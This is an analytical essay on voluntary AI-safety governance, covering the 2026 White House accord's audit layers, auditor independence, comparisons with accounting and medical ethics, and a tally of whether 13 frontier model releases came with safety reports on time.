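The federal approach relies on audits instead of fines. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

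1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

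The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

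The companies hire the auditors themselves. This is normal in business, but it gives auditors a reason to please the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that shows how much this can matter. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose work was randomly rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the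 safety of an AI model.

The companies will largely write the standard as well. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. The auditors are due to be hired a month before those standards are due. An auditor who starts in early January could check whether a company's controls work as the company says, but might have no agreed standard for judging whether those controls are enough.

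No penalty for failing an audit has been announced. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). It also isn't clear whether the public will see the results. If only the board committee sees them, a failed audit might have no more effect than the memos the BART engineers sent their managers.

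The government could still act later. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". In October the task force that oversees the accord warned companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting but started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, soon after the companies' last deadline, so the task force will at least know which of them hired an auditor on time.

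The main international pledge of the autumn, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, lacks even these modest dates. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Without a deadline, it is hard to tell when a company has broken such a promise.

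### Who should write the standard

The best argument for letting companies write their own rules is that AI changes faster than legislation. For example, SB 53 defined serious incidents mainly by deaths and huge losses, and within ten months of its signing hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company in an incident that didn't clearly meet the definition. A company can correct a mistake like that in its own rules in weeks. Its staff also know more about its models than legislators do, and a detailed standard written in 2023 would probably have required tests that are useless now.

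Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has proposed a way to keep this flexibility without leaving each company to judge itself. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that governments authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Companies that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature, but they might compete for clients by being lenient, so the plan depends on a government willing to discipline them.

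In financial accounting, a publicly traded American company can't decide for itself what counts as profit. An independent body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces them. The company still hires its own auditor, but the auditor checks the accounts against a standard the company didn't write. In 2002 Congress created another body to inspect the auditors, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had hidden huge debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

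The White House accord copies much of this system, perhaps because Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to chair the SEC. It has internal controls, an internal check, an outside auditor and a board committee. So far it lacks an independent body to write the standard and another to inspect the auditors.

Accountants mostly agree on how to count money, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether a model would deceive its developers, and a detailed standard written too early could make companies spend time on the wrong tests. That is a good reason to leave the technical thresholds flexible for now. It is a much weaker reason to let companies decide which incidents they report, how soon they report them or who audits them, since legislators can write rules on those points without knowing how to measure deception.

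Accounting also suggests a way to deal with AI companies' separate voluntary policies. Companies often publish "adjusted" profits that look better than the official figure, and the SEC requires them to show how they got from one number to the other. California could similarly require AI companies to list the promises in their voluntary policies that are missing from their legal frameworks, and to explain each omission.

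## How to judge an AI company's published commitment

The professional cases are a useful guide to AI companies only if the professions resemble those companies in the ways that matter. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that they don't. By then companies, governments and others had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought this resemblance gave them undeserved credibility. He wrote that AI development lacks medicine's shared aims, professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and ways of holding people to account.

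### How far the comparison holds

Engineers are a closer match for AI developers than doctors are, because an engineer's employer often has interests that conflict with the public's. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and are legally obliged to put the patient's interests first, whereas private AI developers owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people their systems affect have no comparable claim on them. Drug companies also answer to shareholders, yet they post trial results on time more often than universities do.

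Doctors have also argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and medicine has revised its codes after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. Many doctors still stay silent about unfit colleagues, although the duty to report them is more than 200 years old. A long history therefore doesn't ensure compliance, but it provides precedents. A lawyer who is unsure whether to report a colleague can look up a published opinion, but nobody could give an official reading of OpenAI's framework when critics disputed its wording in February 2026.

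Of Mittelstadt's points, the one about methods has weakened most since 2019. The principles he criticised asked for AI that was "fair" or respected "human dignity", which left developers to decide what those words meant. Safety frameworks are much more specific, although companies still lack reliable tests for some of the capabilities they name. But specific rules aren't enough to ensure compliance. Hospital staff know exactly when to clean their hands, yet they skip it about half the time when nobody is watching.

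Mittelstadt's argument about accountability is stronger. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, while a software developer has no licence to lose. But this comparison leaves out how often medical boards and courts use their powers. The FDA has never fined a sponsor for withholding trial results, and lawyers who stay silent about colleagues' misconduct rarely face charges. Mittelstadt himself says that the principled approach in medicine "has not been an unqualified success". The gap in accountability between the professions and AI companies is smaller than his argument suggests, mainly because the professions do worse than their rules imply. California's power to fine AI companies has narrowed it further.

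An AI company can delete a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A doctor who finds the duty to report inconvenient can break it but can't delete it. This difference seems more important than the ones Mittelstadt stresses, because a company with no broken promises may only have rewritten its rules in time.

AI companies also compete with others that have no comparable code, whereas all American doctors are subject to the same one. A promise that slows Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't slow DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute still recommends that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework.

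The most important promises also apply very rarely. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level has applied to one model. Suppose a company would obey such a rule only half the time. The chance that it obeys on *n* independent occasions in a row is

0.5ⁿ,

which is 50% for one occasion and about 3% for five. So a single halt says little about whether the company would halt again, and nobody would want to wait for five Critical models to find out.

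### Six questions

To judge a published promise, a reader can ask six questions, each based on something that went right or wrong in the professions.

1. **Is it a duty or a goal?** The duty to report misconduct seems to have changed lawyers' conduct more than the goal of 50 unpaid hours did.
2. **Who can change it?** The manager of NASA's booster project could waive a constraint on shuttle launches, and did so six times in a row.
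3. **How often has it applied?** Doctors' failure to report looks far rarer than it is if the count includes doctors who had no unfit colleague to report.
4. **Can outsiders see whether the company followed it?** A small university team could list overdue clinical trials because a public register gave the date of each one.
5. **What did following it cost?** Doctors in the smallest practices, who may depend on referrals from the people they would report, reported much less often than hospital doctors.
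6. **How did the company respond to a breach?** It can deny the breach, explain it, correct it or rewrite the rule. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s reply to its critics revealed more about its attitude to CONSORT than the breaches did.

Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because each one affects how much the others matter. A company that has kept an easy promise 20 times has shown less about its character than one that has kept a hard promise twice. A company deserves no credit yet for keeping a promise that has never applied.

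### The promise to publish a safety report

Leading developers have promised to publish a report on safety tests and limitations, usually called a model card or system card, whenever they release a major model. This promise has applied often enough that we can count how often it was kept. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google has made it at least three times: to the White House in July 2023, under a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies that October, and in Seoul in May 2024.

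The promise is worded as a duty because it requires a specific act, though it is vague about timing. Most people assumed the report would come out with the model, but the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, a group of 60 British lawmakers later asked Google to commit to a timetable and to define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model.

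No company can change these texts alone, but each decides which of its models are important enough to need a report and whether a "preview" counts as a release. A company can also quietly change what it says about future reports. On 16 April 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would regularly publish extra reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had replaced that sentence in the introduction with one saying that it might update its model cards from time to time. Google may have decided to put the results in the card instead, but a reader who saw only the May version wouldn't know that Google had promised extra reports.

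### Thirteen releases

The table covers 13 model releases by four companies where public evidence shows both the release date and whether a report came with the model. A report counts as on time if it appeared on the day of release.

| Company | Model | Released | Safety report | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No |
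| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release | No |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Same day | Yes |
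| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Same day | Yes |

The share on time is

9 / 13 ≈ 69%.

This isn't an estimate for the whole industry, because the 2025 entries are mostly cases that journalists complained about and leave out releases that went smoothly, such as Claude Opus 4 in May. For GPT-5.5 and the last three Anthropic entries, the date on the card is also the best evidence of the release date, so those cards could hardly have counted as late. Without those four, the share is 5 of 9, or 56%.

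Even the dates are less reliable than those on a trial register. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards by the date of their last update, so Gemini 2.5 Pro appears under 27 June 2025, more than two months after its first card was published. Someone who relied on the list would think Google had published that first card much later than it did.

xAI's record shows a different problem. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 came out on 9 July 2026 without a card, which would lower the share to 9 of 14, or 64%. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this.

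Park's report may be unreliable, because the article appears to be AI-written and the same site made a similar claim about the next model that may be wrong. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* says that Grok 4.6 also lacked a card, but xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated the day of the release. Either the site missed the card or xAI posted it after the date on it.

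The table also leaves out the February 2026 update of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google's list has no entry for this update, although Google gave the previous Deep Think its own card in August 2025. Counting both the update and Grok 4.5 as failures would give 9 of 15, or 60%.

### What counts as a major release

The result depends a good deal on which releases count.

| Which releases count | On time | Share |
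|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Only models that advanced the company's own frontier | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The same ten, with GPT-5.4 Pro counted as part of GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| All 13, with Mythos Preview counted from its partners' first access | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| 2025 only | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 2026 only | 8 of 9 | 89% |

The second row roughly follows the White House wording of September 2023, and it leaves out three models because of how their makers described them. Nolan reports that OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says that the model doesn't advance the company's frontier, and Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The share barely changes, but OpenAI's record improves, and two reports that Anthropic published without needing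 to no longer count.

GPT-5.4 Pro is the hardest case. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that it was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and organising cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had released its Pro models without system cards since at least o3-pro. OpenAI gave its side seven weeks later in its *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026), which says that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel, so the ordinary model's results are usually strong proxies for the Pro version's. OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk.

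That policy is reasonable if OpenAI chooses the right cases to test. But people pay for a Pro version because it can do harder things, some of which could be dangerous. Readers of the GPT-5.5 card can at least see how OpenAI handled the problem.

Limited releases are also hard to judge. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that in early 2026 companies gave some models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, but some partners seem to have had the model well before then.

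The result is far worse when products are counted instead of models. A study of 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) found that only four (13%) had their own system card by the end of 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Many of the others presumably run on models that do have cards, but tests of a model can miss what it does once a company connects it to a browser or an email account.

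The difference between 2025 and 2026 is probably the least reliable result, though it looks like the most important, because the sample includes a larger share of 2025's failures than of its successes. Some real improvement is plausible, since California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for these reports, so a company can meet the deadline with one that contains little information.

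### What the reports cost, and how companies responded

Publishing a safety report is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run, but a company that hasn't finished the report still has to delay the model or break its promise. Waiting for the first model card would have delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 22 days, at a time when Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A good record on safety reports therefore shows that a company will accept small delays, but it is little evidence of whether the company would give up a six-month lead.

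Google responded to criticism by calling any suggestion that it had broken its word "inaccurate", according to Fortune. On 2 April 2025 it told reporters that a report was "forthcoming", and two weeks later it published a six-page report. It promised a longer one once the final version of the model was out, and that arrived in late June. In August Google again said that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But Google had also said that it gave the institute access only after the release.

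Google's later conduct was better than its explanation, since it released both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro with model cards. This looks like a correction, though Google never admitted that anything needed correcting. OpenAI, by contrast, replied that the promise didn't cover GPT-4.1. That was a fair reading of the White House text, but it meant that the company making the promise also decided when it applied.

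xAI said that it had tested Grok 4 internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). By the time of Grok 4.6 it was publishing a card with a changelog, which corrected some results within five days. It's hard to tell whether criticism, the new law or a change of staff made the difference.

### What the questions can't detect

A company that promises nothing can't break a promise, so counting breaches alone would make a developer with no safety framework look better than Anthropic, which has published several accounts of its own failures. The six questions help to compare promises, but they are a poor way to compare companies unless the reader also asks what each company hasn't promised.

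They also can't show whether a promise changed anything. Anthropic might have published a card for every model without any pledge to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it. They think this would help show whether companies behaved differently than they would have anyway. It would work best if companies also described their practices before they signed.

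The largest gap is conduct inside the company. A safety report is due when a model is released, so a model used only internally may never need one. A report can also be on time and still leave out the tests that went badly. Unlike researchers who run clinical trials, AI companies generally don't file a test plan beforehand, so nobody outside can tell whether a company ran ten tests and reported only the best seven.

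Good conduct can be just as hard to see. An AI company may hold back a model because of its safety framework and never say so, particularly if competitors could learn from an announcement what the company was working on.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offer reassurances that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. California's investigation of OpenAI supports this concern, because most of the company's incidents became known only after a subpoena.
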